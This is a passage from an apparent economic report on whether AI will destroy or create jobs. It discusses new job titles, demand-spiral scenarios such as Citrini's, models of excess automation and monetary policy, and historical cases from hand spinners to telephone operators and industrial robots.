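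The 60% figure is probably also too high. The Census Bureau does not report how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that every title within an occupation had the same number of workers. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5% of its workers as doing new work.

In a later study, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) matched confidential survey answers to job titles one by one. Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3% of workers had titles added since 1970, whereas the older method gives about one in three. The direct count may be somewhat low, because the researchers set a stricter test for matching an answer to a new title than to an old one. They could not extend the count back to 1940, so the 60% figure for the period since then has no direct correction.

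Even by the lower figure, nearly one worker in five does a kind of work that a forecaster in 1970 would not have listed. The figure does not show whether the new work made up for the work that disappeared, because the Census Bureau rarely removes obsolete job titles.

### Inventions that aid workers and inventions that replace them

To learn where new job titles come from, the 2024 study compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's job titles, which indicate what its workers produce, and with descriptions of its tasks in an official dictionary of occupations. A patent that resembled an occupation's products counted as an aid that could make those products better or more varied, and one that resembled its tasks counted as automation. For example, the study linked a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails to nail technicians as an aid, and a 1976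 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine to mail handlers as automation. The same patent can be both, as with a system for securing data that aided computer scientists and automated the work of office machine operators.

Occupations with 10% more exposure to the aiding patents gained new titles about 1.8% faster over a decade. Automation patents did not predict new titles once the researchers took the aiding patents into account. Employment grew in occupations exposed to aiding patents and shrank in those exposed to automation. Inventors might have been following occupations that were already growing, so the researchers also looked only at patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the results held.

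New work mostly came from inventions other than those that automated jobs, often in different occupations. This weakens the view that automation itself produces the jobs that replace the ones it destroys. The effects of automation patents and aiding patents are hard to separate, though, because occupations exposed to one kind were usually exposed to the other (the correlation was 0.74 after 1980). A patent's wording is also an imperfect guide to how firms used the invention. Autor and colleagues found that automation patents had reduced employment more strongly since 1980, while the benefit of aiding patents had not grown. They call this a tentative sign that automation "may be pulling ahead".

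New work also follows demand. New titles appeared faster in occupations that gained customers as the population changed, and more slowly in those that faced competition from Chinese imports. The 2026 study compared counties where the US government financed large factories during the Second World War with similar counties. The share of workers in new job titles did not differ between the two groups in 1940, but by 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories, against a national average of 7.2%. This evidence supports the pessimists too, since a fall in demand for an occupation would destroy existing jobs and slow the arrival of new ones.

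### Who gets the new jobs

New work goes disproportionately to young, educated people in cities. Autor and colleagues found that workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have a new job title than high-school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-wage factory and office jobs. Since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid health and personal services.

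Job titles added between 2000 and 2018 paid about 5% more than long-established work done by similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, and about 10% more if the title was linked to technology. Titles added in the 1970s paid no more than the long-established work. The researchers think the extra pay shrinks as more people learn the skills, though they cannot rule out from their data that demand for the older skills has declined.

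An office clerk whose tasks AI takes over is unlikely to get one of the best new jobs. A linear chain of reasoning can correctly predict that the clerk will lose out, even if it is wrong about the number of jobs in the country.

### Whether new tasks have kept pace with automation

Counting job titles does not show whether people gained as much work as they lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure that balance in their 2019 article. Since automation lowers labor's share of income and new tasks raise it, they took the change in that share in each industry, removed the part that changes in wages and machine prices would explain, and treated the rest as a change in tasks. They counted a negative remainder over several years as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement.

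Between 1947 and 1987, the effects of automation and new tasks were about equal. Total pay per head of population grew by 2.5% a year, according to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. Between 1987 and 2017, new tasks appeared at only about half the rate of automation. Pay per head grew by an average of 1.33% a year, with hardly any growth after 2000. Slower productivity growth also held back pay.

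These estimates measure the balance between losses and gains better than they measure either one. If an industry automates ten tasks and creates ten equally valuable ones, labor's share stays the same and the estimates show no change. Other events can also look like automation in the estimates. If firms gained the power to charge higher prices without raising pay, labor's share would fall even though no machine had taken over a task.

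Forecasters use the estimates anyway because they have little else. Korinek and colleagues based their modest scenario on the 1987–2017 rate and assumed fewer new tasks in their other two scenarios. None of the three uses the one-for-one rate of the postwar decades. The next table applies their formula to the extreme scenario, changing only this rate.

| New tasks for people per automated task | Labor share in 2030, extreme scenario |
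|---|---|
| 0 (their assumption) | 45% |
| 0.5 (roughly the rate in 1987–2017) | 55% |
| 1 (roughly the rate in 1947–1987) | 66% |

Without AI, the labor share would be 60%. It is higher in the last row because people regain as many tasks as they lose, and the automated tasks become so cheap that they account for little spending. The same AI, spreading at the same speed, could therefore sharply reduce workers' share of income or raise it, depending on a number that nobody can yet measure for AI.

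### Will people do the new tasks?

For eight decades, Americans kept finding new kinds of work, at a rate that varied a good deal, while machines could not do most of that work. This record only partly supports the common optimistic argument that new jobs will appear because they always have.

Leontief argued in 1983 that people would lose their central role in production as horses had lost theirs to tractors. Susskind similarly expects machines to push people into an "ever-shrinking set of activities" (quoted in Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, *New Frontiers*, 2021). The history since 1940 counts against these forecasts so far. The variety of work grew as employment in farming, textiles and mining fell, and labor's share of income went up in some decades and down in others.

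But solar panels created work for electricians partly because people had to install them. An AI system might do the tasks that its arrival creates, such as checking code that another AI system has written. Fofanah's simulation, in which AI competed for the extra jobs when firms expanded, shows how this could happen. If new work pays extra only until enough people have learned it, an AI system that learned the work in months, and that firms could then copy, would also shorten that period.

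One reply is that customers will still want some services from a person. The 2026 study offers some support. It used a language model to sort the new job titles, and about two-thirds of the people in new work had titles with no link to technology, such as drama therapist and conference planner. However, this work paid only about 1% more than comparable older work, while new work with technology-linked titles paid about 4% more. Demand for human service might therefore provide many jobs, but not especially good ones. The titles also date from before customers could choose an AI therapist, so they are poor evidence of what people will prefer when a machine is much cheaper.

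Another reply is that somebody must take responsibility for the result. Payment rules sometimes require this, as they do for American radiologists, but one person may be able to answer for the work of many AI agents. Responsibility seems likely to preserve some jobs in most professions, but perhaps not many in each.

Physical work is the safest from AI for now. New technology has often created hands-on jobs, such as solar photovoltaic electrician, which entered the census index in 2018. How long physical work stays safe depends on progress in robotics, which Korinek and colleagues leave out of their scenarios.

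### New jobs since the arrival of chatbots

The census research cannot yet show how many jobs AI has created. The 2026 study covers workers up to 2023, but its list of titles ends in 2018, so anyone whose occupation arose with ChatGPT is either in an older category or missing from the count of new work. Counting "artificial intelligence specialists" would not solve this, because that title has been in the index since 2000 and covers people who built much earlier systems.

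AI projects on Upwork combine tasks in new ways, which is closer to direct evidence of new kinds of work, since occupations can begin that way. But the Upwork comparison does not measure how many people do this work full time, or show whether they outnumber the writers who lost commissions.

Autor and colleagues suggest searching people's own descriptions of their jobs for new specialties, which could reveal new occupations years before the Census Bureau updates its index. In the meantime, a forecast that uses either zero or the postwar rate for new work rests on an assumption.

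## Whether job losses can spiral through falling demand

New kinds of work employ people only if somebody buys what they produce. Korinek and colleagues assume in their scenarios that somebody will. The feedback version of the linear chain raises the worry that too few people will, because layoffs cut spending and so cause more layoffs. Ordinary recessions work partly this way, so the idea can't be dismissed outright. The dispute is over whether AI would start such a spiral and what would stop it.

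### The Citrini scenario

The best-known account of job losses spiraling through falling demand is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini Research wrote with the investor Alap Shah. It came out on 22 February 2026, written as a memo from June 2028, and Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

The trouble begins when AI agents become so good at writing code that companies threaten to build their own tools instead of renewing software subscriptions, and software firms have to cut their prices. These firms charge by the user, so they also lose 15% of a client's licenses when that client lays off 15% of its staff. The software firms respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on AI, and other companies with large office payrolls do the same. A typical company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees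 and $20 million on AI.

Laid-off professionals then take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year drives for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down pay for those already doing such work. Professionals who still have jobs save more in case they are next. The best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4%. Companies that sell less buy more AI to protect their profits, and the cycle repeats. Citrini calls it a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

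Finance makes matters worse. Software firms default on their loans, the life insurers that hold those loans run short of capital, and lenders begin to doubt the soundness of the $13 trillion in American home mortgages. Tax revenue falls along with wages while Congress argues. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak, and the labor share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years.

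The social media post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones 1.7% on the next trading day. Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears* linked losses among delivery, payment and software companies to the essay. American Express, which Citrini had named as a victim, lost about 7%. But President Trump had also raised tariffs that weekend, and both indexes regained 0.8% on the Tuesday, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Decline on Week Start* (2026). The fall shows how nervous investors were about AI, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is right.

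### What could replace the lost spending

Citrini calls AI's output "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates in the real economy. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replied that no such thing exists, because every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone. If the labor share falls by ten percentage points, the owners of capital receive those ten points, and they spend, lend or invest the money. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities, bases the argument on the identity that output equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises, at least one of the four must rise too.

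The identity is correct, but it also holds in recessions. When people try to spend less than the economy can produce, firms cut production until output matches spending. In Citrini's scenario, output does fall, for two quarters in a row by mid-2027. The identity therefore rules out ghost GDP but not a slump, and whether a slump happens depends on whether anything makes up for the lost spending.

Lower prices might slow such a spiral, and Albrecht argues that they are the brake it seems to lack. In Citrini's story, AI agents cut the commission that a home buyer's agent earns from 2.5–3% to under 1%, find cheaper insurance and drive down delivery fees. Customers save every dollar that those companies lose, but Citrini follows only the losses and, like most linear chains, omits the spending that the savings make possible. However, lower prices can take time to slow a spiral, and debts do not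 shrink when prices fall, so a family whose pay falls by a quarter still owes the same mortgage.

Investment can also support demand. In Citrini's scenario, technology companies keep spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centers while consumers cut back. Albrecht points out that this is enormous demand, which pays builders, electricians and chipmakers. Citadel put AI investment at about $650 billion, or 2% of American GDP, in early 2026. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* credits strong AI investment with helping global growth survive higher tariffs. But companies build data centers because they expect customers. If they came to expect a consumer slump, they might stop building just when the economy most needed the spending, though that would also slow the spread of AI and therefore the layoffs.

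Computing power also limits how fast AI can replace workers. Citadel argues that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than people use today, which would raise its price. Firms would then keep people in the jobs where AI cost more.

Policy is the last thing that might stop a spiral. Axios doubted that Washington would let unemployment rise without acting aggressively. Citrini itself recalls that the federal government ran deficits of 15% during the pandemic, when the country was producing less. In an AI boom the country could produce more, so there would be more goods to buy with the same checks. Interest-rate cuts cannot make human intelligence scarce again, as Citrini points out, but they only have to raise spending to stop a spiral, and the new jobs need not resemble the old ones.

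Citadel concludes that a lasting slump would require faster AI adoption, near-total replacement of labor, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. These conditions are stricter than necessary. Economists have since built models in which much smaller changes reduce total spending.

### Why firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why executives might go ahead with layoffs even if they can see that this will lose them customers. A firm that automates keeps all the savings but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because the workers it lays off also shopped at its rivals.

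Their model has N identical firms that sell the same product. Each chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI, and each automated task costs one worker a job. The model uses these symbols:

- w is the wage for a task, c is the cost of having AI do it, and s = w − c is the saving.
- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the firms' product.
- η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits.
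- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w is the spending that the firms together lose for each automated task.
- k measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into the business rises as a firm automates more.

Since the N firms share the market equally, each loses only ℓ/N in sales for every task it automates. It keeps automating until the next task would cost as much to integrate as it gains, which happens when it has automated a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The difference is the excess:

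excess automation = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. On a task that pays $1, the firm saves $0.70, which is s. The displaced worker loses $0.70 and would have spent half of it on the firms' product, so ℓ is $0.35. The table uses these values and sets k at 1.

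| Number of firms | Share of tasks each firm automates | Share that would maximize their joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% |
| 7 | 65% | 35% |
| Very many | 70% | 35% |

A monopolist bears the full loss of sales caused by its own automation, so it stops automating at the most profitable point. With very many firms, each automates twice the 35% that would be best for them jointly. Their profits are then no higher than if nobody had automated, whereas at 35% they would have risen by about 6% of the original wage bill. Workers' total income falls by 49% instead of 24.5%.

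Firms automate this much even if they foresee the fall in demand, because each does better by doing so whatever its rivals do. For the same reason, they would break a promise to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore recommend an automation tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per task, equal to the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates the task. In the illustration with very many firms, the tax is $0.35 for each $1 task. It halves the saving from automation, so each firm automates 35% of its tasks.

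In this model, a universal basic income or a tax on profits would not reduce layoffs, because neither changes what a firm gains by automating one more task. Shah's proposed tax on windfall gains from AI, which he described in Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), has the same limit, though it could pay for help to people who lose their jobs. The automation tax has practical problems too. The tax office would have to measure how much each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad. The right rate also depends on how displaced workers fare. If they found better-paid jobs, the formula would call for a subsidy instead of a tax.

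#### Testing the assumptions

The size of the effect depends on workers spending half their income on the product of the firms that laid them off. That is plausible for a whole economy but not for any real industry. Bookkeepers buy very little bookkeeping, so an accounting firm that replaces them loses almost no customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a model with many industries to show a larger problem, since layoffs in one would reduce sales in all the others. But such a model would also have to include the money customers save when services get cheaper.

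The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the product and that none of the money paid for AI returns as spending. The paper relaxes the assumption about owners. In the illustration, each automated task saves the firm $0.70 and cuts workers' spending by $0.35. If owners spent half of that saving on the product, total spending would stay the same (leaving aside the cost of integration). Firms in a competitive market would still automate past the point that maximizes their joint profits, but there would be no shortage of demand to cause a spiral.

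Even in the basic version of the model, firms produce as much as before and weaker spending only lowers the price, so no machines stand idle and no second round of layoffs follows. The model gives a good reason to think competing firms could automate too much, but it does not show an economy spiraling downward. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not reached the necessary scale and speed, and say they have identified a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

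### An AI slump or an AI boom

Unlike the layoff-trap model, which has no central bank, the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) gives one a central role. Workers in the model spend everything they earn. The richest tenth of the population owns the capital and saves a larger share of its income as it gets richer. Wages adjust slowly, so the economy can have unemployment. In the numerical example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and potential output by 10%.

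How much the economy actually produces depends on the central bank. The table, calculated from the model's formulas, shows where output ends up if it starts at 100.

| | Output | Owners' income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| With AI, real interest rate unchanged | 93 | 40 | 53 |
| With AI, full employment | 110 | 47.3 | 62.7 |

If the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) stays the same, owners go on spending and investing 40 in total. Workers spend every dollar they receive, but they now receive 57 cents of each dollar of output instead of 60 cents. The owners' 40 used to support output of 40/(1 − 0.60) = 100, and it now supports only 40/(1 − 0.57) = 93. Output falls even though the economy is more productive, because the firms that automated to cut costs also reduced their customers' income.

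This is the feedback that Citrini describes, but it eventually stops because each round of lost spending is only 57% as large as the one before. Output would keep falling only if the labor share kept falling or owners cut their spending too. Citrini's drop in the labor share, from 56% to 46%, would still reduce output by about 19% in the same formula. Neither case involves anything like the near-total replacement of labor that Citadel thought necessary, though both require the central bank to do nothing.

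If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, output ends up 10% higher and workers earn about 4.5% more, even though they receive a smaller share of output. Their spending still drops at first, because it takes years to build the machines that raise output.

#### What can stop the central bank

AI reduces the demand for labor before most of the productivity gains arrive, so keeping everyone employed at first requires lower real wages. Employers seldom cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise for real wages to fall. Citadel and Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump nominated to lead the Federal Reserve, argued in early 2026 that higher productivity holds inflation down. Fornaro and Wolf agree that it eventually does, but they expect inflation to rise first, especially with so-so automation, which replaces workers without raising productivity much. If a central bank allowed no extra inflation,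 unemployment would rise.

The later problem is the zero lower bound. A central bank cannot push interest rates far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay to lend. Once the investment boom ends, weak spending by workers lowers the interest rate that would keep everyone employed. If that rate falls too far below zero, the central bank cannot match it and the economy stays depressed.

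This trap is probably harder to fall into in practice than in Fornaro and Wolf's example, where the real return on bonds starts at only 0.5% and cannot go below zero. A central bank with 2% inflation can reach a real rate of −2% by setting its nominal rate at zero.

Conditions in late 2026 were far from the trap. In late November, investors expected higher interest rates because of stronger growth and elevated inflation, according to International Business Times' *Nasdaq Plunges 4.6% Before Dramatic Rebound* (2026). In Citrini's scenario, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds instead starts falling from 4.3% to 3.2% around the end of 2026 as investors anticipate weaker consumption. Inflation with strong investment looks more like the early phase of Fornaro and Wolf's story, but tariffs and the energy crisis that followed the conflict in the Middle East could explain the inflation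 without AI.

#### Employment subsidies

Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments pay part of firms' wage bills, funded by a tax on the owners of capital. The subsidy makes labor cheaper, which restrains prices, and raises workers' incomes, which supports spending. A cut in taxes on labor would work the same way. A small subsidy would not change firms' decisions about automation, so the country would keep productivity gains that it might lose under an automation tax. But if the subsidy comes when everyone already has a job, the extra spending forces the central bank to raise interest rates, and firms invest less.

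Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump. Their model is simple, and they call their numbers highly speculative. In it, the same AI could shrink the economy by 7% or expand it by 10%, depending on policy, so a forecast that leaves out the central bank cannot show which will happen.

### If machines did all the work

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* uses an imaginary island to show how far automation would have to go to destroy demand by itself. The island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who eat only fish and coconuts. When nets are invented that catch fish without people, all the workers move to picking coconuts. They still earn wages, and fish is cheaper, so they may be better off. Then a machine is invented that picks coconuts, and the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces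 200 items although its machines could make 10,000.

On Imas's island, one remaining kind of paid work is enough to prevent the collapse. The collapse also requires that the owners want nothing more. If they wanted boats, concerts or bigger houses, people or machines would have to produce them.

In Imas's numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. With a labor share of 60%, people on average spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 of each extra dollar. They also spend a basic amount of 38 regardless of income, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts the labor share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Average spending from each extra dollar drops to 0.235, the basic amount rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want, and output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

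Imas thinks output would probably not fall in reality, partly because the labor share would have to collapse. In this example a smaller fall is enough. With a basic amount of 40, output drops below 100 once the labor share falls below about 57%. But the example makes the severe assumptions that lower prices hardly lead anyone to buy more and that nobody invests what owners save. If lower prices raised the basic amount to 60, the labor share could fall to about 29% before output shrank. When Imas adds investment, a slump happens only if there is a floor under interest rates, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

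His other reasons for doubt are stronger. People keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably act before the economy shrank. He proposes a government investment fund with shares that nobody can sell. It would pay every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's fund does from its oil wealth, so people would have money to spend even without wages.

### The running example with unchanged prices

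In the running example, AI does 20% of the work of 1,000,000 people. Suppose that firms cut 200,000 jobs and keep their prices the same, so the 200,000 salaries become extra profit. Suppose also that workers spend all their pay and that owners spend or invest 70% of the extra profit on things that people make:

200,000 × 0.7 = 140,000

That money pays for 140,000 new jobs. The other 30% leaves a shortfall of 60,000 wages, so 60,000 of the displaced workers find no job at the old wage. If each missing job then leads to the loss of another half a job, as in the feedback form of the chain, total losses are 60,000 + 30,000 + 15,000 and so on, which approaches 120,000.

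| Share of extra profit that owners spend or invest | Shortfall, in wages | After further rounds of lost spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 0% | 200,000 | 400,000 |

The last row is the linear chain's forecast, which is correct only if owners do nothing with the money and nobody else responds. The middle row also leaves out policy. A central bank or government could prevent the further rounds by raising spending by the equivalent of 60,000 wages. For example, the government could tax the unspent 30% and give it to people who would spend it. Lower prices would also shrink the shortfall, because part of the money would go to customers, who generally spend more of it than owners do.

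### When a spiral is possible

Job losses can spiral through falling demand only if several things go wrong at once. The savings from automation have to go mostly to people who neither spend nor invest them. The central bank has to be unable or unwilling to make up for the lost demand, because inflation is too high or interest rates are already near zero. The government also has to do too little to offset the loss. Each of these has happened before, but usually not all together for long. They are more likely to coincide if AI spreads so fast that layoffs outpace both investment and legislation.

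Fear and debt could make a spiral worse, and Citrini's story is stronger on this point than its critics allow. People who expect to lose their jobs save more before their pay falls, so spending can drop by more than layoffs alone would cause. Households that borrowed based on professional salaries might default, and banks that lose money lend less. Fornaro and Wolf's model and the running example both omit these effects. They also omit new kinds of work that might employ some displaced workers, which could weaken the spiral.

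The danger is also greater for some countries than for the world as a whole. Citrini imagines India losing much of its software-services exports, which bring in more than $200 billion a year, as foreign clients switch to AI. All output would still be someone's income, as Albrecht points out, but most of the clients' savings and the AI companies' profits would go to people outside India, who might spend little of that money there. The Indian central bank could not easily cut interest rates to make up for the lost spending, because the rupee would already be falling.

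## What earlier waves of automation did to workers

Economists have studied many cases in which machines took over the work of large groups of people. Total employment usually held up or recovered, but many of the people who lost the work did not recover, and some saw their pay collapse before their jobs disappeared. Linear chains of reasoning get the effect on total employment wrong, and reassuring accounts of economic history often leave out the harm to displaced workers.

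### Hand spinners and handloom weavers

Before factories, spinning was probably the largest source of work in Britain outside farming. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, spun yarn by hand in 1770, nearly all women. Machines took over the work within a few decades. By 1851 textile factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

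Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared two surveys of the same places. Among the parishes that appear in both, only one had little or irregular work for women around 1770, but half did by the 1830s. The surveys can't show how many women lost work, and hard times in farming may explain part of the shortage. However, respondents in some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning unprompted.

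Cheap machine-spun yarn helped weavers at first, because people still had to weave it by hand. In the early nineteenth century, one British man in ten wove cotton, and weavers earned two or three times as much as laborers, according to Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1803, wove only about half as fast as a good hand weaver. It was still profitable because weavers' pay was so high, and partly because women ran the looms for lower wages and longer hours. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only a laborer's wage, factories would not have found power looms worth installing until about 1822.

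The looms kept improving, cloth got cheaper, and hand weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s. The number of hand weavers, which had peaked at close to 250,000 between 1810 and 1820, fell only after that, so anyone counting only jobs would have noticed the damage late. By the middle of the century, building laborers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers.

Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) recounts how the economist David Ricardo first believed that machines would help workers but changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles.

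### Engels' pause

Pay also lagged behind output across the British economy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by only 12%, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, then climbed back by 1900.

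In Allen's explanation, the new technology raised the demand for capital, which roughly doubled the rate of profit. Owners reinvested their profits, and once they had built enough factories and machines, which took decades in Britain, wages grew in line with productivity. Wages also depend on how quickly capital can grow in Korinek and colleagues' model of AI.

Other economic historians dispute this account. Gregory Clark thinks that wages rose faster and output more slowly than in Allen's figures, so that workers gained more than anyone else. Allen finds Clark's data unconvincing. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that wages grew slowly but thinks productivity did too. According to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2020), he finds that wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by 16%.

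Much of the disagreement between Allen and Crafts is about prices. If bread gets more expensive and cloth does not, mill workers can receive the same share of the mill's income as before and still afford less food. Crafts finds that pay kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers made, so labor's share changed little. Allen's reply to this general argument is that labor's share also fell in current prices, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The dispute matters for AI because slow wage growth caused by expensive food is not evidence of how machines affect wages.

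### American farming

Farming fell from about a third of American jobs to about 2% over roughly a century. Farm output almost tripled in that time, as David George of Andreessen Horowitz points out, and total employment grew enormously.

Farming's share of jobs fell from 33% to 2% over a century, or less than 3% a year, and this slow pace probably protected many farm workers. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of workers retire each year, so an occupation can shrink almost that fast without anyone losing a job, provided that few young people join. The number of farm workers also fell more slowly than farming's share of jobs, because the workforce was growing.

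Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) describes Hillary Vipond's study of English bootmaking, which followed the trade through census records from 1851 to 1911. Machines eliminated 152,000 artisans' jobs while 144,000 new jobs appeared. Established bootmakers rarely lost their work, but young men stopped entering the trade.

A century-long average can hide much faster local changes. After the Second World War, mechanical pickers took over the cotton harvest in the American South within about two decades, and many sharecropping families lost their livelihoods. George's totals cannot show what happened to those families.

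### Telephone operators

Around 1920, young women connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the main telephone company, was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half its workforce. AT&T then began installing equipment that let customers dial their own calls. After two or three years of preparation at an exchange, the changeover took minutes.

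*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses differences in when cities switched to dial telephone service. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. The study compares 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

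The employment rate of the next generation of young women did not fall in cities that had switched, relative to cities that had not, because more of them became typists, secretaries or food-service workers. The limited wage data show no sign that their pay fell. Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations and favored the one that employers found new uses for workers who had become available. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression, when employers had less reason to hire.

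The operators themselves did worse. Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because they usually changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 operators. Ten years later, those whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those elsewhere, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

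A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities had similar results. A year later, 51 of them had jobs, either with the telephone company or in other industries, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

These effects would probably have been larger if operators had usually stayed in the job for life, but AT&T lost up to 40% of them a year even without automation. Like the local multipliers, the comparison misses effects that reached every city equally, but it separates the people who lost the work from those who would have taken it up later, which national totals cannot do.

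### Industrial robots

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how industrial robots affected American workers between 1990 and 2007. According to NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, they measured how quickly 19 industries adopted robots in other countries, then identified the parts of the United States with many jobs in those industries. Using foreign adoption makes it less likely that a local boom or slump caused both the use of robots and the job losses.

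They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If about 60% of adults have jobs, a thousand workers come from a population of about 1,670 adults, and 0.2% of that is 3.3 people:

(1,000 / 0.6) × 0.002 ≈ 3.3

Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* puts the national loss at 3.3 jobs per robot. In the local area, each robot eliminated about six jobs, according to MIT Sloan. The national loss is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods. It is also less certain, because it depends on assumptions about trade between regions.

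MIT Sloan puts total job losses at about 400,000, or roughly 0.3% of American employment. Acemoglu himself warned that people can overstate the effect. The estimate covers whole areas, not individuals, so it can't show whether the people without work were former factory workers or young people who never got a factory job.

Robots affected employment differently in different countries. Feigenbaum and Gross note that studies of automation often find displaced workers but disagree about total employment. Among the studies they list, Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs in Germany made up for the factory jobs lost to robots, and Graetz and Michaels found no clear loss of total employment across a group of rich countries. Applying the American figure to Germany would have predicted net job losses that did not happen.

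### Import competition from China

Imports from China hit many American factory towns in the same years as robots did. Although trade differs from automation, its effects show how long a local recovery can take. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the areas most exposed to Chinese imports still had lower employment rates and incomes in the late 2010s, years after the surge in imports had ended. National employment had reached record levels by then.

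Economists had expected many people to leave such places for areas with more jobs, but relatively few did. Like Glenrio, these towns fit the knock-on form of the chain fairly well.

### How optimists and pessimists use history

George cites accounting as proof that software creates more jobs than it destroys, writing that the United States "lost ~1M 'bookkeepers' and gained ~1.5M 'financial analysts'" after spreadsheets arrived. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, makes a similar argument about Excel and accountants.

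George's account is muddled, since the sentence before says that better software led to "an explosion of bookkeepers". Autor and Thompson's figures show about 500,000 fewer accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980, though their category may not match his. Even if both of his totals are right, they do not show that any bookkeeper became an analyst. Analysts usually need a degree, and many of the new ones were probably young graduates. Demand for analysts may also have risen for reasons unrelated to spreadsheets, such as the growth of finance. The example is good evidence that office work did not run out, but we learn little from it about what happened to the bookkeepers.

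His travel agent example has the same gap. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000. The national employment rate, adjusted for aging, is about the same as it was then, and George infers from this that the displaced workers found other jobs. But there were so few travel agents that the national rate would be almost the same even if none of those workers had found another job.

The hand spinners are a counterexample to George's claim that mass displacement is "just not what happens, ever!" Schneider stresses that their case was unusual, because spinning employed so many people and output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Their case is therefore a poor guide to ordinary inventions, but perhaps a better one to a technology that suddenly makes a very common kind of work cheap.

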